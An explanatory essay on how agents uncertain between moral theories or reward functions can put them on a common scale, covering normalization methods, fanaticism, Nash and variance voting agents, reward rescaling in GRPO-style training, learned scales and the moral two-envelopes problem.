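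Another way to measure a theory's influence, besides its distance from complete indifference, borrows the idea of voting power, which is the chance that a single vote decides an election when all the ways the others might vote are equally likely. The measure starts from complete uncertainty about how an agent's credence is divided among theories, then adds a tiny amount of credence to one of them. The chance that this changes the agent's choice is multiplied by how much better the new choice is on that theory, in the same normalized units the agent uses to choose. Theories have equal say if this expected gain is the same for all of them, and only variance normalization meets that condition.

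The result depends on counting the size of the gain. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues prove in *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons* that if only the chance of changing the decision counts, equal say leads to a different rule, which equalizes the average difference between pairs of options. They find the version that counts the size of gains more natural, so their case for variance depends partly on that judgment.

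### One decision or every possible decision

Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord prefer broad normalization, but in their book with Bykvist from the same year, MacAskill and Ord tentatively prefer the narrow version, which recalculates the scales for each decision.

Their main practical reason is that nobody knows where an option ranks among all conceivable options, whereas people can roughly rank the ones they face. They also think the narrow version better handles theories on which some options cannot be compared at all. Even slight credence in such a theory could leave the expected value of almost every option undefined. The earlier paper's reply to the practical point was that it aimed to define the correct choice, not to supply a usable procedure. That reply is less helpful to someone building a machine, which has to compute its scales somehow.

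Narrow normalization ignores stakes when there are only two options. The min-max spread equals the gap between the two scores, and the mean-max spread and the standard deviation both equal half of it. Dividing by any one of these gives every candidate that isn't indifferent the same normalized gap. The agent therefore picks the option favoured by the larger share of its credence, even if only a hangnail is at stake according to that side and a life is at stake according to the other.

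With three options the scales can also make preferences run in a circle. MacAskill and colleagues describe a manager, Jason, who must hire one of three applicants and is unsure which moral considerations matter. His credences and rankings are:

| Credence | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | A | B | C |
| 30% | B | C | A |
| 40% | C | A | B |

If each view scores its applicants 2, 1 and 0, the expected scores are 1.0 for A, 0.9 for B and 1.1 for C, so Jason should hire C. If A withdraws, the scales change and B beats C by 60% to 40%. When the applicants are compared in pairs, A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues prove that every narrow statistical method produces cycles like this across decisions, which is one of their reasons for preferring the broad version.

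MacAskill and colleagues doubt that people with circular preferences risk becoming a money pump, paying for one trade after another until they are back where they began. They cite work by the philosopher Arif Ahmed on cycles that arise only across separate decisions. They aren't sure how serious the inconsistency is, but say it would be reasonable to adopt the broad version because of it.

Christian Tarsney found a problem that worries them more. An agent gives credence 4/9 to theory $T_1$, on which options A, B and C score 20, 10 and 0. It gives 5/9 to $T_2$, on which the scores depend on the state of the world. That 5/9 divides into 2/9 for state 1, where the scores are 20, 10 and 0, and 3/9 for state 2, where they are 0, 10 and 20. The expected scores on $T_2$ are therefore 8, 10 and 12. Their spread is a fifth of the spread on $T_1$, so normalization multiplies $T_2$'s scores by five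 relative to $T_1$'s, and C comes out best. Now the agent learns that state 1 does not obtain. Its credences become 4/7 and 3/7, the two spreads are equal, and A comes out best, even though the agent has just ruled out the only state in which A also scored highest on $T_2$.

The problem arises because averaging over two opposed states shrinks the spread on $T_2$, and the rule then scales up what remains. MacAskill and colleagues tentatively respond by scoring outcomes instead of uncertain prospects, and taking one expectation over theories and states together. Both theories then have a spread of 20 from the start, and A ranks first both before and after the news. However, the agent can no longer give weight to a moral theory that includes its own rule for handling risk, such as one that requires making the worst possible outcome as good as possible. The remedy also narrows the case for recalculating,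 since the agent no longer rescales a theory merely because the facts are uncertain.

### When an unlikely candidate's stakes grow

Recalculation is most attractive when an improbable candidate suddenly has far more at stake. Suppose an agent gives credence 0.95 to $R_1$ and 0.05 to $R_2$. Over the plans it knows about, each has a spread of 10, so min-max normalization gives each a scale of 0.1. The agent then discovers a new plan that raises the spread of $R_2$ to 1,000 and leaves that of $R_1$ unchanged. Multiplying credence, scale and spread gives the most that each candidate can contribute to the decision:

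| | $R_1$ | $R_2$ |
|---|---|---|
| Before the discovery | 0.95 × 0.1 × 10 = 0.95 | 0.05 × 0.1 × 10 = 0.05 |
| After, fixed scales | 0.95 × 0.1 × 10 = 0.95 | 0.05 × 0.1 × 1,000 = 5 |
| After, recalculated scales | 0.95 × 0.1 × 10 = 0.95 | 0.05 × 0.001 × 1,000 = 0.05 |

With fixed scales, the agent would give up everything that matters on $R_1$ to get the full thousand points on $R_2$, as long as its credence in $R_2$ was above about 1%. Philosophers call this swamping, or fanaticism in extreme cases. With recalculated scales, the agent would give up only about half a point of $R_1$ for the same gain.

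A defender of recalculation can point out that the original one-to-one rate came from two ranges of 10, calculated before the agent knew about the new plan. If the agent had known about the plan from the start, the same rule would have made one point of $R_1$ worth 100 points of $R_2$. Fixed scales therefore make the agent's behavior depend on the order in which it discovered its options. A defender of fixed scales can answer that a gain a hundred times larger is a hundred times more important if $R_2$ is correct, just as a small risk of a huge loss can justify buying insurance. That answer is convincing if the one-to-one rate reflected something true about the two rewards, but much weaker if the rate was only a convention for sharing influence.

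Recalculating also has a drawback for $R_2$. It keeps $R_2$ from dominating one decision with enormous stakes, but it makes the agent almost ignore $R_2$ in all the ordinary ones. A difference of 10 points, which used to be the whole range of $R_2$, contributed 0.05 to a decision. It now contributes 0.0005, even when the new plan has no bearing on the choice.

Brian Hedden argues that no constant exchange rate between average and total utilitarianism prevents one from swamping the other. In an example of his that MacAskill and colleagues quote, one unit of average happiness is treated as equal to one unit of total happiness. An agent can raise the world's population from 6 billion to 24 billion by halving average happiness. If average happiness starts at 1, this is a loss of half a unit on the average view and a gain of six billion units on the total view. The agent should therefore go ahead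 unless it is more than 99.9999999916% confident in the average view. Other constant rates have the same problem, because for any given fall in average happiness, the average view dominates when the population increase is small and the total view dominates when it is large. This looks like an argument for letting the rate vary with what is at stake. Hilary Greaves and Toby Ord, however, are inclined to accept that the total view should dominate.

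Baker (2024), in *Expected Choiceworthiness and Fanaticism*, argues that normalization is the wrong solution. He imagines someone with equal credence in Peter Singer's demanding view of what rich people owe to the poor and in Dudeism, a self-styled religion, based on the film *The Big Lebowski*, that teaches people to take it easy. This person should surely put far more time and money into helping others than into bowling. If normalization gives the two views equal weight, it erases this difference in stakes.

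The example works because the comparison seems obvious, and MacAskill and colleagues propose normalization only for theories that cannot be compared. But their defence implies that normalization does not prevent swamping between theories that can be compared. They accept that two moral theories might agree on every verdict while one holds that everything matters a million times more. Normalization would treat these as the same theory. An agent that believes the difference is real has no reason to remove it by normalizing, so the amplified theory can still dominate its decisions.

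For comparable theories, MacAskill and colleagues reply that tiny chances of vast gains also cause trouble under ordinary uncertainty, so whatever solves the problem there will probably solve it here. Baker doubts that the solutions carry over. One caps how much an agent can value anything, but total utilitarianism has no cap, so an agent who gives it some credence can't impose one without replacing it with a different theory. He suggests that approaches with another structure may do better, such as an imagined parliament whose delegates bargain on behalf of the theories.

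### Deciding with an incomplete list of plans

An agent that sets its scales from all the plans available at the start needs a list of those plans, which quickly becomes unmanageable. Suppose the agent will make ten yes-or-no choices and receive a signal with two possible values before each one. It then has 2<sup>2046</sup> deterministic plans, a number with 616 digits. It will also later think of options it had not considered at the start.

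A commenter on Armstrong's *Intertheoretic utility comparison* raised the difficulty of listing plans and recommended rules that an agent can estimate by sampling. That favours the standard deviation, since a random sample of plans gives a fair estimate of it but can easily miss the best and worst plans. The estimate will change as the agent samples more, so in practice its scales will change too. But the agent could take one large sample and then stop, so the difficulty of listing plans weakens the case for keeping the first scales without showing that the agent should replace them at every step.

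In the same discussion, the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano suggested postponing most of the problem. An agent could give each of two theories half its resources for now and leave most of the negotiation to a future in which people understand better how to combine values. It would behave like an organization whose members disagree about what matters. He thought interim rules should be judged more by how well they work than by their elegance. This is a good reason not to lock in scales permanently, but not much of a reason to rerun the same formula whenever the options change, because new options don't bring a better understanding of how to combine values.

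Christiano also proposed giving one extra dollar the same value on every theory, a rule that needs no list. He argued that most real decisions concern small changes, while min-max scales depend on extreme outcomes that the agent will never bring about. Another participant objected that the rule depends only on a theory's local properties, so two very similar utility functions could receive very different weights.

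He then found a more serious flaw in his proposal. Suppose the value of spending $x_i$ dollars on theory $i$ is $a_i \log x_i$, where $a_i$ is a constant. Each extra dollar is worth $a_i/x_i$, which falls as spending rises. To make an extra dollar worth 1 on every theory, the agent must set the scale at $k_i = x_i/a_i$. A theory that receives less money therefore gets a smaller scale, which leads the agent to spend even less on it.

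Each time the agent recalculates the scales and then divides its budget as well as it can, the new spending on each theory is proportional to $p_i x_i$, the credence times the old spending. Suppose the agent has a budget of $100, initially split equally between two theories, with credences of 0.6 and 0.4. The less probable theory receives $40 after the first round, about $31 after the second and $23 after the third. After ten rounds it receives less than $2, and the amount keeps shrinking toward zero. If the agent had kept its first scales, the split would have stayed at $60 and $40.

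Here a rule meant to treat the theories alike gave everything to the more probable one, although the credences never changed and no new option appeared. Christiano concluded that the rule might still be sensible for learning what people value, but not for moral uncertainty. The failure shows that it can be dangerous to let the agent's own past choices change the scales. It doesn't extend to every form of recalculation, because min-max scales depend on the whole range of plans, not on current spending.

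### Nash voting and variance voting

Ecoffet and Lehman built two learning agents that divide influence among moral theories and tested them on grid-world versions of the trolley problem. A runaway trolley will hit $X$ people unless the agent diverts it onto a track with one person. Under their utilitarian theory, every harm counts, so diverting scores −1 and doing nothing scores −$X$. Under their deontological theory, only harms the agent causes count, so diverting still scores −1 but doing nothing scores 0.

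Their first design, Nash voting, gives each theory its own voting program and an equal budget of votes. At each step, the programs draw on their budgets to vote for or against every action. The agent weights the votes by its credence in each theory and takes the action with the highest total. The programs learn by competing to maximize their own theories' scores, and the design needs no common scale.

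The second design, variance voting, removes the strategy. The agent learns $Q_i(s,a)$, the total future score by theory $i$ of taking action $a$ in state $s$ and then following its current policy. Where $n$ is the number of actions and $\mu_i(s)$ is the average of their scores, it computes

$$\sigma_i^2 = \mathbf{E}_s\Big[\frac{1}{n}\sum_a \big(Q_i(s,a)-\mu_i(s)\big)^2\Big]$$

and picks the action with the highest value of $\sum_i p_i\, Q_i(s,a)/\sigma_i$. (The full formula has a tiny extra constant to prevent division by zero.) The scale is therefore $1/\sigma_i$, averaged over the states the agent meets.

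In the basic trolley problem, the Nash agent followed the theory with the higher credence, however many people were on the track. Each voting program used all its votes because there was no later decision to save them for. When an episode contained two trolley problems and the stakes of the second were unknown, the programs learned to hold some votes back, and the agent became somewhat sensitive to stakes. The variance agent was sensitive to stakes even in the single problem, because averaging over states allows one decision to matter more than usual to a theory. Normalizing over only the two options would prevent this.

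Another test added the option of pushing a large man onto the track to stop the trolley, and put two people on the side track:

| Theory | Push the man | Divert the trolley | Do nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian | −1 | −2 | −$X$ |
| Deontological | −4 | −1 | 0 |

Diverting the trolley is a natural compromise. The variance agent chose it when the credences were fairly close, and more readily as $X$ grew. The Nash agent almost never did, because the theory with more credence could determine the choice, which was then the option it ranked highest. Training the programs without telling them which theory they faced produced some compromises.

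Variance voting did worse when Ecoffet and Lehman added a "doomsday" button that scored −300 on the utilitarian theory and −10 on the deontological one. Neither theory favoured pressing it, but in many cases its presence changed the agent's choice from diverting to doing nothing, because it increased the utilitarian variance far more than the deontological variance. If the variance is taken over one decision with ten people on the main track, the button raises the credence in utilitarianism needed for diverting from 50% to about 77%. Nash voting was unaffected. An engineer could delete an option that every theory ranks last, but Ecoffet and Lehman see no obvious way to extend this to subtler cases.

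In the variance agent, the policy determines which scores the agent expects, the scores determine the scales, and the scales determine the policy. The scales settled in all the reported experiments, but Ecoffet and Lehman constructed an example in which they cannot. The scales also depend on the credences. The agent learns a separate estimate of each theory's variance for every mix of credences, so that designers can change the credences without retraining. Changing the credences therefore also changes the exchange rates, which should not happen according to the case for fixed scales.

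### Rescaling rewards during training

Engineers often rescale rewards just to keep learning stable. PopArt, which DeepMind researchers introduced in 2016, keeps a running mean and standard deviation of the values a network is learning to predict, and uses them to normalize those values. Whenever these statistics change, PopArt adjusts the network's last layer so that the network's predictions in the original units stay the same. DeepMind later used PopArt to train a single agent on dozens of Atari games, with separate statistics for each game so that those with large scores did not dominate the training.

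GRPO, the method that led a Japanese translation model to answer in English, recalculates much more often. For each question, it samples a group of answers, subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward, and divides by the group's standard deviation. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) point out in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* that this division gives extra weight to questions the model nearly always gets right or nearly always gets wrong. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to this kind of training, gives the example of eight answers that split seven to one. If rewards are 0 or 1, the standard deviation is 0.33, compared with 0.5 for an even split, so the question with the seven-to-one split gets a multiplier one and a half times as large.

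The exchange rate here is between questions, and it shifts as the model improves, even though nobody has decided that one question matters more than another. Engineers more commonly normalize over a whole batch of questions, which doesn't change the questions' relative weights. The difference between these two methods resembles the difference between broad and narrow normalization.

Dr. GRPO, the corrected method from Liu, Chen and colleagues, drops the division by the standard deviation. It also drops a division by answer length that had weakened the penalty on long wrong answers. Wrong answers then stopped growing longer during training, and a model with seven billion parameters scored 43.3% on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition. Since the method removes both divisions, these results don't isolate the effect of rescaling. Bay and Yearick (2026) argue more directly in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO,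 and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*. They prove that for right-or-wrong rewards the group's standard deviation is exactly the size of the training update, so whether to divide by it determines where the model learns and how strongly.

When training uses several rewards at once, dropping the division can do harm. *GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) rescales each reward separately within the group before adding them, as Ichihara and colleagues did for translation, and then normalizes the sum over the batch. Suppose two sampled answers are scored by two pass-or-fail rewards. Ordinary GRPO gives the same signal whether the better answer passes one more test than the other or two more, because it divides the total reward by its spread. Normalizing each reward separately makes the signal twice as strong when the better answer passes two more.

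They trained a small model to use software tools, rewarding both correct calls and correct format:

| Method | Average accuracy | Correct format |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 30.2% | 76.3% |
| GRPO without the standard deviation | 29.3% | 0% |
| GDPO | 32.8% | 80.7% |

In mathematics, where the second reward was for short answers, a small model reached 29.4% accuracy on AIME with GDPO, compared with 23.1% with GRPO. A larger model gained less, and its accuracy was slightly lower on two of the five benchmarks.

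Separate normalization makes the relative weight of each reward depend on how often the model earns it. Suppose that early in training, 8 of 16 answers are short enough and 2 are correct. The standard deviations are 0.5 and 0.33, so a point for length is worth about 0.66 points for correctness. Later, 15 answers are short enough and 8 are correct. A point for length is now worth about 2.1 points for correctness, about three times as much as before, even though the designers' stated weights are the same.

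*BalCapRL* (2026), a paper on image captioning, proves that two captions in a group with the same weighted total generally receive different signals when each reward is normalized separately. Ordinary GRPO would give them the same signal. *BalCapRL* presents the difference as an advantage because the signal retains more detail about each reward. But if a designer chose the weights to state how much of one reward is worth giving up for another, training follows a different exchange rate from the one specified.

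Stated weights are an unreliable guide to what a model will prioritize. When Liu, Dong and colleagues cut the weight on length from 1 to 0.5, the share of overlong answers barely changed under either method, apparently because brevity was much easier to learn than correctness. Giving the length reward only for correct answers worked better. With GDPO, this change raised the larger model's AIME accuracy from 53.1% to 57.7%, but the share of overlong answers also rose, from 0.2% to 12.3%.

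Rescaling can also change where training ends, as well as how quickly it gets there. *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (2026) analyzes a reward with a bonus for variety among the sampled answers, and calculates that dividing by the standard deviation shifts the final probability of the best answer by up to 0.19. Nine-billion-parameter models trained with groups of four and eight ended within 0.01 of the predicted values.

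A shifting exchange rate doesn't show that a model plans its choices to influence its scales. The training program computes the spread from answers the model has already produced, then treats it as a constant while adjusting the model. The formula doesn't reward the model for giving an answer now that would make the scales more favourable later. The drift in the length example would occur even in a model that had no information about how its rewards were normalized. A model would show planning only if it could predict how its choices would affect the scales and accepted a loss by its present scales to change the later ones. An experimenter could look for this by running the same task with frozen and adaptive scales and comparing the early choices.

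## The case for treating the scale as something to be learned

With either fixed or recalculated scales, the household robot cannot use its owner's remark that a missed dinner would be a far greater loss than a dirty flat. A third approach treats each scale as another unknown, so the robot can use the remark as ordinary evidence.

### Pairing each candidate with a scale

On this approach, a hypothesis is a pair consisting of a candidate reward function $R_i$ and a scale $k$. The agent gives a credence $p(i,k)$ to every pair and maximizes

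$$\sum_{i,k} p(i,k)\, k\, E_{i,k}[R_i],$$

where $E_{i,k}$ is the expectation supposing that both parts of the pair are correct. If the scale makes no difference to how many points a plan earns, this reduces to the familiar weighted sum, with each candidate's scale replaced by the average of its possible scales.

Suppose the scale of $R_1$ is known to be 1, and the agent thinks the scale of $R_2$ is equally likely to be 1 or 10. The expected scale of $R_2$ is 5.5, which is also the effective exchange rate between the two rewards. If the agent then sees evidence that is nine times as probable under a scale of 10 as under a scale of 1, its credence in 10 rises to 0.9, and the exchange rate rises to 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 1 = 9.1.

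The agent is still dynamically consistent. "$R_2$ with scale 1" and "$R_2$ with scale 10" behave like two candidates, each with a fixed scale. The agent updates its credence in each by Bayes' rule, so the proof for fixed scales applies unchanged.

For example, suppose the agent gives credence ½ to each reward and must choose between six points of $R_1$ and one point of $R_2$. Before choosing, it will see a test that comes out positive with probability 0.9 if the scale is 10 and 0.1 if the scale is 1. The test has no bearing on which reward is correct. At the start, always taking $R_1$ is worth 3, always taking $R_2$ is worth 2.75, and taking $R_2$ only after a positive test is worth 3.775. The third plan is best, and the agent will still want to follow it after seeing the result. The expected scale is 9.1 after a positive test and 1.9 after a negative one, so one point of $R_2$ is worth more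 than six points of $R_1$ only if the test is positive.

Those two later values average to 5.5, so the agent cannot predict which way its expected scale will move. In general, this holds for a candidate's whole weight, which is its credence times its expected scale. By contrast, the robot that recalculated its scales could have worked out at noon that its exchange rate would fall from 5 to 2.5 by evening. The agent that learns its scale also keeps the same exchange rate for a conditional trade. Before the test, it values a unit of $R_2$ delivered only after a positive result at 9.1 units of $R_1$ delivered on the same condition, and it still does after a positive result.

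Now suppose the robot thinks a cooking point is worth either 2 or 8 cleaning points, with equal probability. The expected rate is 5, so the robot chooses plan B, the smaller dinner with more cleaning. If the owner's remark is four times as probable when the rate is 8, the expected rate rises to 6.8 and the robot switches to plan A, the full dinner, even though its credence that the job is cooking is still 1/3.

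However, the robot could have done the same sum in cooking points. A cleaning point is then worth either 1/2 or 1/8 of a cooking point, which averages to 0.3125. This makes a cooking point worth only 3.2 cleaning points, so before hearing any remark the robot would choose plan C and cook nothing. It acts differently only because it chose another unit, since its credences in the two ratios are the same.

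### The two-envelopes problem for moral weights

The two-envelope problem is a similar puzzle about money. One envelope contains twice as much as another, and you hold one of them unopened. If yours contains $x$, the other seems equally likely to contain $x/2$ or $2x$, which averages to $1.25x$, so you should switch. But the same argument would then imply that you should switch back.

The moral version concerns how much an animal's welfare counts compared with a human's. Suppose it counts either 0.01 or 1 times as much, with equal probability. If we fix the value of human welfare at 1, the expected value of animal welfare is 0.505. If we instead fix the value of animal welfare at 1, human welfare is worth either 100 or 1, which averages to 50.5, so animal welfare is worth about 0.02 times as much as human welfare.

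| Hypothesis | Human, in human units | Animal, in human units | Human, in animal units | Animal, in animal units |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The animal counts 0.01 times as much | 1 | 0.01 | 100 | 1 |
| The animal counts the same | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Average at even odds | 1 | 0.505 | 50.5 | 1 |

The two answers differ by a factor of about 25. According to the first calculation, someone who can give the same benefit to either ten animals or one human should help the animals (5.05 against 1), but according to the second, they should help the human (10 against 50.5).

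The gap appears whenever the ratio is uncertain. In *Solution to the two envelopes problem for moral weights*, St. Jules (2024) notes that the expected value of a ratio multiplied by the expected value of its inverse always exceeds 1 unless the ratio is constant. He takes an example from Holden Karnofsky of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, in which a chicken counts either 1% as much as a human or not at all, at even odds. In human units, a chicken's expected value is 0.005, so helping 300,000 chickens is better than helping 1,000 humans. In chicken units, a human's expected value is infinite, so helping the humans is better no matter how many chickens could be helped instead.

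One suggested remedy is to average the ratios geometrically, which gives the same answer in either unit. In the example with 0.01 and 1, the animal would be worth 0.1 of a human and the human worth 10 animals. But any credence that the animal doesn't count would make the geometric mean zero. In *The Moral Two Envelopes Problem and the Moral Weights Project* (2024) and the discussion below it, Derek Shiller makes the more basic objection that the ratios and their probabilities do not contain enough information to determine any average.

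### What a choice of unit assumes

In his example, an oracle reveals that a donation to one imaginary charity does either ten times as much good as a donation to a second or half as much, and both seem equally likely. The right choice depends on what you would conclude about each charity if you learned the answer. If you know that the first does 10 units of good, the second does either 1 or 20, which averages to 10.5, so the second is slightly better. If you know that the second does 1 unit, the first does either 10 or 0.5, which averages to 5.25, so the first is much better.

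Choosing a unit therefore means assuming which quantity stays the same across the hypotheses. Using the human as the unit assumes that animals feel less if the ratio is 0.01 than if it is 1, while using the animal as the unit assumes that humans feel more. These are different joint hypotheses with the same ratios. Money envelopes work the same way. If they hold $10 and $20, $x$ stands for $10 in one case and $20 in the other, and switching gains or loses exactly $10.

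An agent that keeps either unit throughout will choose consistently. Suppose a study will raise the credence that the animal counts equally to 0.9 or lower it to 0.1, with even chances. In human units, the animal will be worth 0.901 or 0.109, which averages to 0.505. In animal units, the human will be worth 10.9 or 90.1, which averages to 50.5. Given a choice between helping 20 animals and one human, an agent using human units plans to help the animals whatever the result, while an agent using animal units plans to help them only if the credence rises to 0.9, and both will follow their plans.

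An agent that changes units midway can make trades that are certain to leave it worse off. Suppose it can initially help one human and 40 animals. Using human units, it gives up helping the human in order to help three more animals, because it values helping those three at 1.515 humans. It then switches to animal units, in which a human is worth 50.5 animals, so it gives up helping all 43 animals in order to help one human. It could have helped that human and 40 animals, which is better under both hypotheses. Nothing it learned justified the second trade. Changing the unit multiplied the scale of the unequal hypothesis by 100, which had the same effect as making that hypothesis 100 times as likely relative to its rival.

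Consistency forbids changing the unit, then, but it can't tell the agent which unit to adopt.

### Uncertainty about facts and uncertainty about values

Brian Tomasik, in an essay on his website Reducing Suffering, thinks that the problem has a solution only when the uncertainty is factual. His example is a choice between sparing two elephants and sparing one human a temporary pain. One view counts each individual equally. The other weights them by number of neurons, and an old estimate gave an elephant about a quarter as many as a human. (He keeps this figure for simplicity, although a newer one gives elephants about three times as many neurons as humans, nearly all in the cerebellum.) Helping the elephants is twice as good as helping the human on the first view and half as good on the second. If the two views get equal weight, helping the elephants has 1.25 times the expected value of helping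 the human when helping the human is the unit, and the ratio is reversed when helping the elephants is the unit.

Suppose first that the agent is sure what it values, such as the firing rate of certain neurons that produce pleasure. It has measured this rate in humans but not in elephants. A happy human is worth 1, and two happy elephants are equally likely to be worth 0.5 or 2. The elephants' expected value is 1.25, so creating them is better than creating the human. Correctly converting the values to elephant units wouldn't change this, because the agent already knows the sizes of the possible gains and losses.

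Next suppose the agent knows all the facts about both brains but is unsure which of two utility functions is right. Each function can be multiplied by any positive number without changing what it recommends. If the agent multiplies the one that favours the human by 1,000, creating the human is worth 500.5 and creating the elephants is worth 251. Tomasik holds that no multiplier is the right one, so any expected value is arbitrary. He thinks the average looks more meaningful than it is because both functions are utilitarian and differ only in their numbers. He compares averaging the two functions to averaging the badness of a stubbed toe on a utilitarian view with the badness of a lie on a view that forbids lying.

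He finds that min-max normalization makes the two buttons exactly equal in this case, but he rejects it as a general rule. Under that rule, someone unsure whether to care about all animals or only about themselves would probably have to be selfish, because a person can achieve a much larger share of the best possible outcome for one individual than for every animal on Earth.

The difficulty arises within one person's preferences as well as with other species. Tomasik quotes an example from Alex Mennen in which a person prefers C to B and B to A, and thinks it equally likely that the step from A to C is twice or ten times the step from A to B. They can have B for certain, or a lottery with a 20% chance of C and an 80% chance of A. If the step from A to B is the unit, the lottery has an expected value of 1.2 and B is worth 1. If the step from A to C is the unit, the lottery is worth 0.2 and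 B has an expected value of 0.3. An agent that is learning somebody's reward function can easily face this problem, and a table of the possible functions with their credences would not settle what it should do.

### Human welfare as the unit

St. Jules argues, against Tomasik, that most uncertainty about animals' moral weight is factual, because people care about suffering from knowing what it feels like, not from holding some theory of what it is. Finding out that the brain has 86 billion neurons instead of 100 billion doesn't make anyone's headache matter less. We still don't know how far other creatures have the same kind of experience, so he thinks human welfare should be the unit and uncertainty should affect only the value of the animals.

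He compares this to the discovery that ice is a form of water. Someone who values water learns that there is more of it in the world than they thought, but the water in their glass is worth the same as before.

Shiller uses a similar argument to defend the Moral Weights Project, in which the research organization Rethink Priorities estimated the welfare capacities of farmed species. The project assumed hedonism, the view that only pleasant and unpleasant experiences matter. It fixed humans at 1 and not existing as a subject of welfare at 0, while the values in between varied between models. One model might use brain size as evidence of how much an animal can suffer, and another might use its behaviour when hurt. These features were meant as evidence about experience, not as valuable in themselves, so Shiller thinks the project averaged over factual hypotheses and mostly avoided the problem.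 He makes an exception for one model, which gave extra value to "higher" pleasures, and reports that removing it would change little.

This defence works only if there is a fact about how much a chicken suffers that doesn't depend on how people classify its states. Tomasik and Carl Shulman have both suggested that there may be no such fact. If "suffering" is partly an evaluative word, then deciding which states of a chicken or an insect count as suffering is a moral question, and the scaling problem returns. Shiller finds this more plausible for insects than for chickens.

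Lukas Finnveden made a different objection in the comments on Shiller's post. In his example, a person who has lost all memory of pleasure and pain can benefit either a human or an alien. The alien's welfare might be worth half as much as the human's, the same, or twice as much. With no experience to go on, the person is indifferent, so they agree to help the human in return for a penny. They then regain human experience and adopt it as their unit. Whatever that experience was like, the alien's welfare is now worth more than the human's on average, so they pay two pennies to help the alien instead. They lose a penny overall, which they could have predicted before the first trade.

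Shiller replies that a person with well-formed probabilities couldn't be in this position. If the alien will be worth more on average whatever human experience turns out to be worth, then it is already worth more when the person averages over those possibilities, and they should never have been indifferent. The only exceptions are probabilities spread over so wide a range that every particular value gets a probability of zero or the averages become infinite, and such probabilities are known to cause sure losses for unrelated reasons. If the person is indifferent at the start, some experiences must lead them to favour the human. A very intense pain, for example, might convince them that humans are unusually sensitive.

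Finnveden accepted this but pointed out that people would then need a prior expectation of how bad pain could be, and would have to ask whether their own pain had surprised them. He had never seen anyone try this, and he suspected that the exercise makes no sense because the question is really about values.

Another commenter described a human and an alien who have just met in space when an accident sets a friend of each adrift. They can save only one friend, and both think that moral worth depends only on the number of neurons. The human thinks there is a 25% chance that the alien has a tenth as many neurons as a human, a 50% chance that it has the same number and a 25% chance that it has ten times as many, so its expected number of neurons is 3.025 times the human number. The alien reasons the same way and concludes that the human is worth 3.025 aliens. Each would therefore save the other's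 friend.

St. Jules accepts such disagreements, since the two species have different experiences and may value slightly different things. They could also trade. This answer is reasonable for pain, because neither species can show the other what its pain feels like. It is less convincing for neurons, which anyone can count. Two reasoners with the same finite prior could not both expect the other species to have more neurons for every possible count of their own. At least one of them must have wrongly treated the ratio as independent of what they had learned about themselves.

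Finnveden's story matters less, though, for the consistency of an actual person. St. Jules observes that nobody starts outside human experience and then acquires it. People form the idea of suffering from their own experience and can use that unit from the beginning, so they never make the switch that causes the loss.

He also admits that "human welfare" is not a single unit. Someone might be unsure whether an unpleasant feeling matters half as much as a frustrated preference or twice as much. If both are equally likely, each has an expected worth of 1.25 times the other, and the person may not be able to tell by introspection which to hold constant. He proposes doing the calculation once for each possible reference point and combining the results by a method that requires no common scale.

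### Amplified theories

Uncertainty about a scale makes sense only if there is a true scale to be uncertain about. For moral theories, the most ambitious proposal is a universal scale, on which all theories assign amounts of the same quantity, moral value. Two theories can then disagree about how much moral value an act has, just as two people can disagree about a building's height. Some philosophers doubt that such a scale exists. Gustafsson grants for the sake of argument that it does, and shows that the arbitrariness returns in another form.

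If theories use a universal scale, there can be two versions of utilitarianism that rank every option and every gamble alike, but with all differences in value, say, ten times as large on the second. The second is an amplified variant of the first, meaning that $V_2(x) = kV_1(x) + c$ for every option $x$, with $k$ greater than 1. An agent must divide its credence in utilitarianism between these versions and any others. But the arguments for utilitarianism, such as Harsanyi's theorem, support every version equally. Gustafsson finds it hard to see how any argument could favour a theory over an amplified variant of it.

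The two joint hypotheses pair the same theory with different scales, so the likelihood ratio between them is always 1. An agent that starts with even credence in scales of 1 and 10 will have an expected scale of 5.5 for as long as it keeps any credence in the theory. An agent that starts with credence 0.9 in the smaller scale will have an expected scale of 1.9. Both update correctly, but no evidence will ever bring their expected scales together, and each behaves exactly like an agent that fixed its scale at the outset.

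Trying to be neutral about the scale makes matters worse. An agent that treats every doubling alike must give equal credence to scales of 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, and those credences can't add up to 1. If the credences halve as the scale doubles, with 1/2 in a scale of 2, 1/4 in 4, 1/8 in 8 and so on, each scale adds 1 to the expected scale, which is therefore infinite. The theory then outweighs every rival whose expected scale is finite.

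Gustafsson also doubts that the agent's overall moral judgments could supply the missing scale. Many different sets of judgments satisfy Riedener's axioms, and choosing one set seems as arbitrary as choosing the exchange rates directly.

His objection does not affect the consistency of learned scales. He himself says that maximizing expected moral value satisfies separability and never leads to a plan that every theory ranks below another, as long as the agent uses the same comparisons between theories throughout. For this reason he thinks the approach may still be the best available, even if its recommendations are partly arbitrary. With learned scales, the comparisons between the pairs must stay the same, but the average rate can change with the evidence.

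### Where evidence can reach a scale

Amplified copies of a theory are hard to tell apart because nothing outside the theory depends on its amplitude, but the scale of many reward functions reflects facts about what someone wants. How much a missed dinner would matter, for example, is a fact about the robot's owner. If the owner would pay €40 to have dinner cooked when cooking is the job, but only €5 to have the flat cleaned when cleaning is the job, the robot has evidence about the exchange rate between the two reward functions. It can keep learning from later remarks as long as it keeps money as its unit and a euro matters equally to the owner in both cases.

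Facts about sentience can also change an agent's scale if the agent has settled what it values. For someone who cares about pain as such, learning more about pain in chickens changes the expected weight of chickens. The same findings would not help settle whether autonomy also matters.

Theories that share a good are an intermediate case. Shiller thinks two theories can share a scale if they value the same thing for exactly the same reasons. A commenter had offered him a case in which animal charities do 500 units of good and global health charities 1 unit if hedonism is true, but 1 and 1,000 if it is false. At even odds, global health wins by 500.5 to 250.5. Shiller points out that a broader theory might care about pain just as much as hedonism does and add the value of a flourishing life, which he supposes only humans can have:

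| Theory | Animal charities | Global health charities |
|---|---|---|
| Hedonism | 500 | 1 |
| Hedonism plus flourishing | 500 | 1,000 |
| Average at even odds | 500 | 500.5 |

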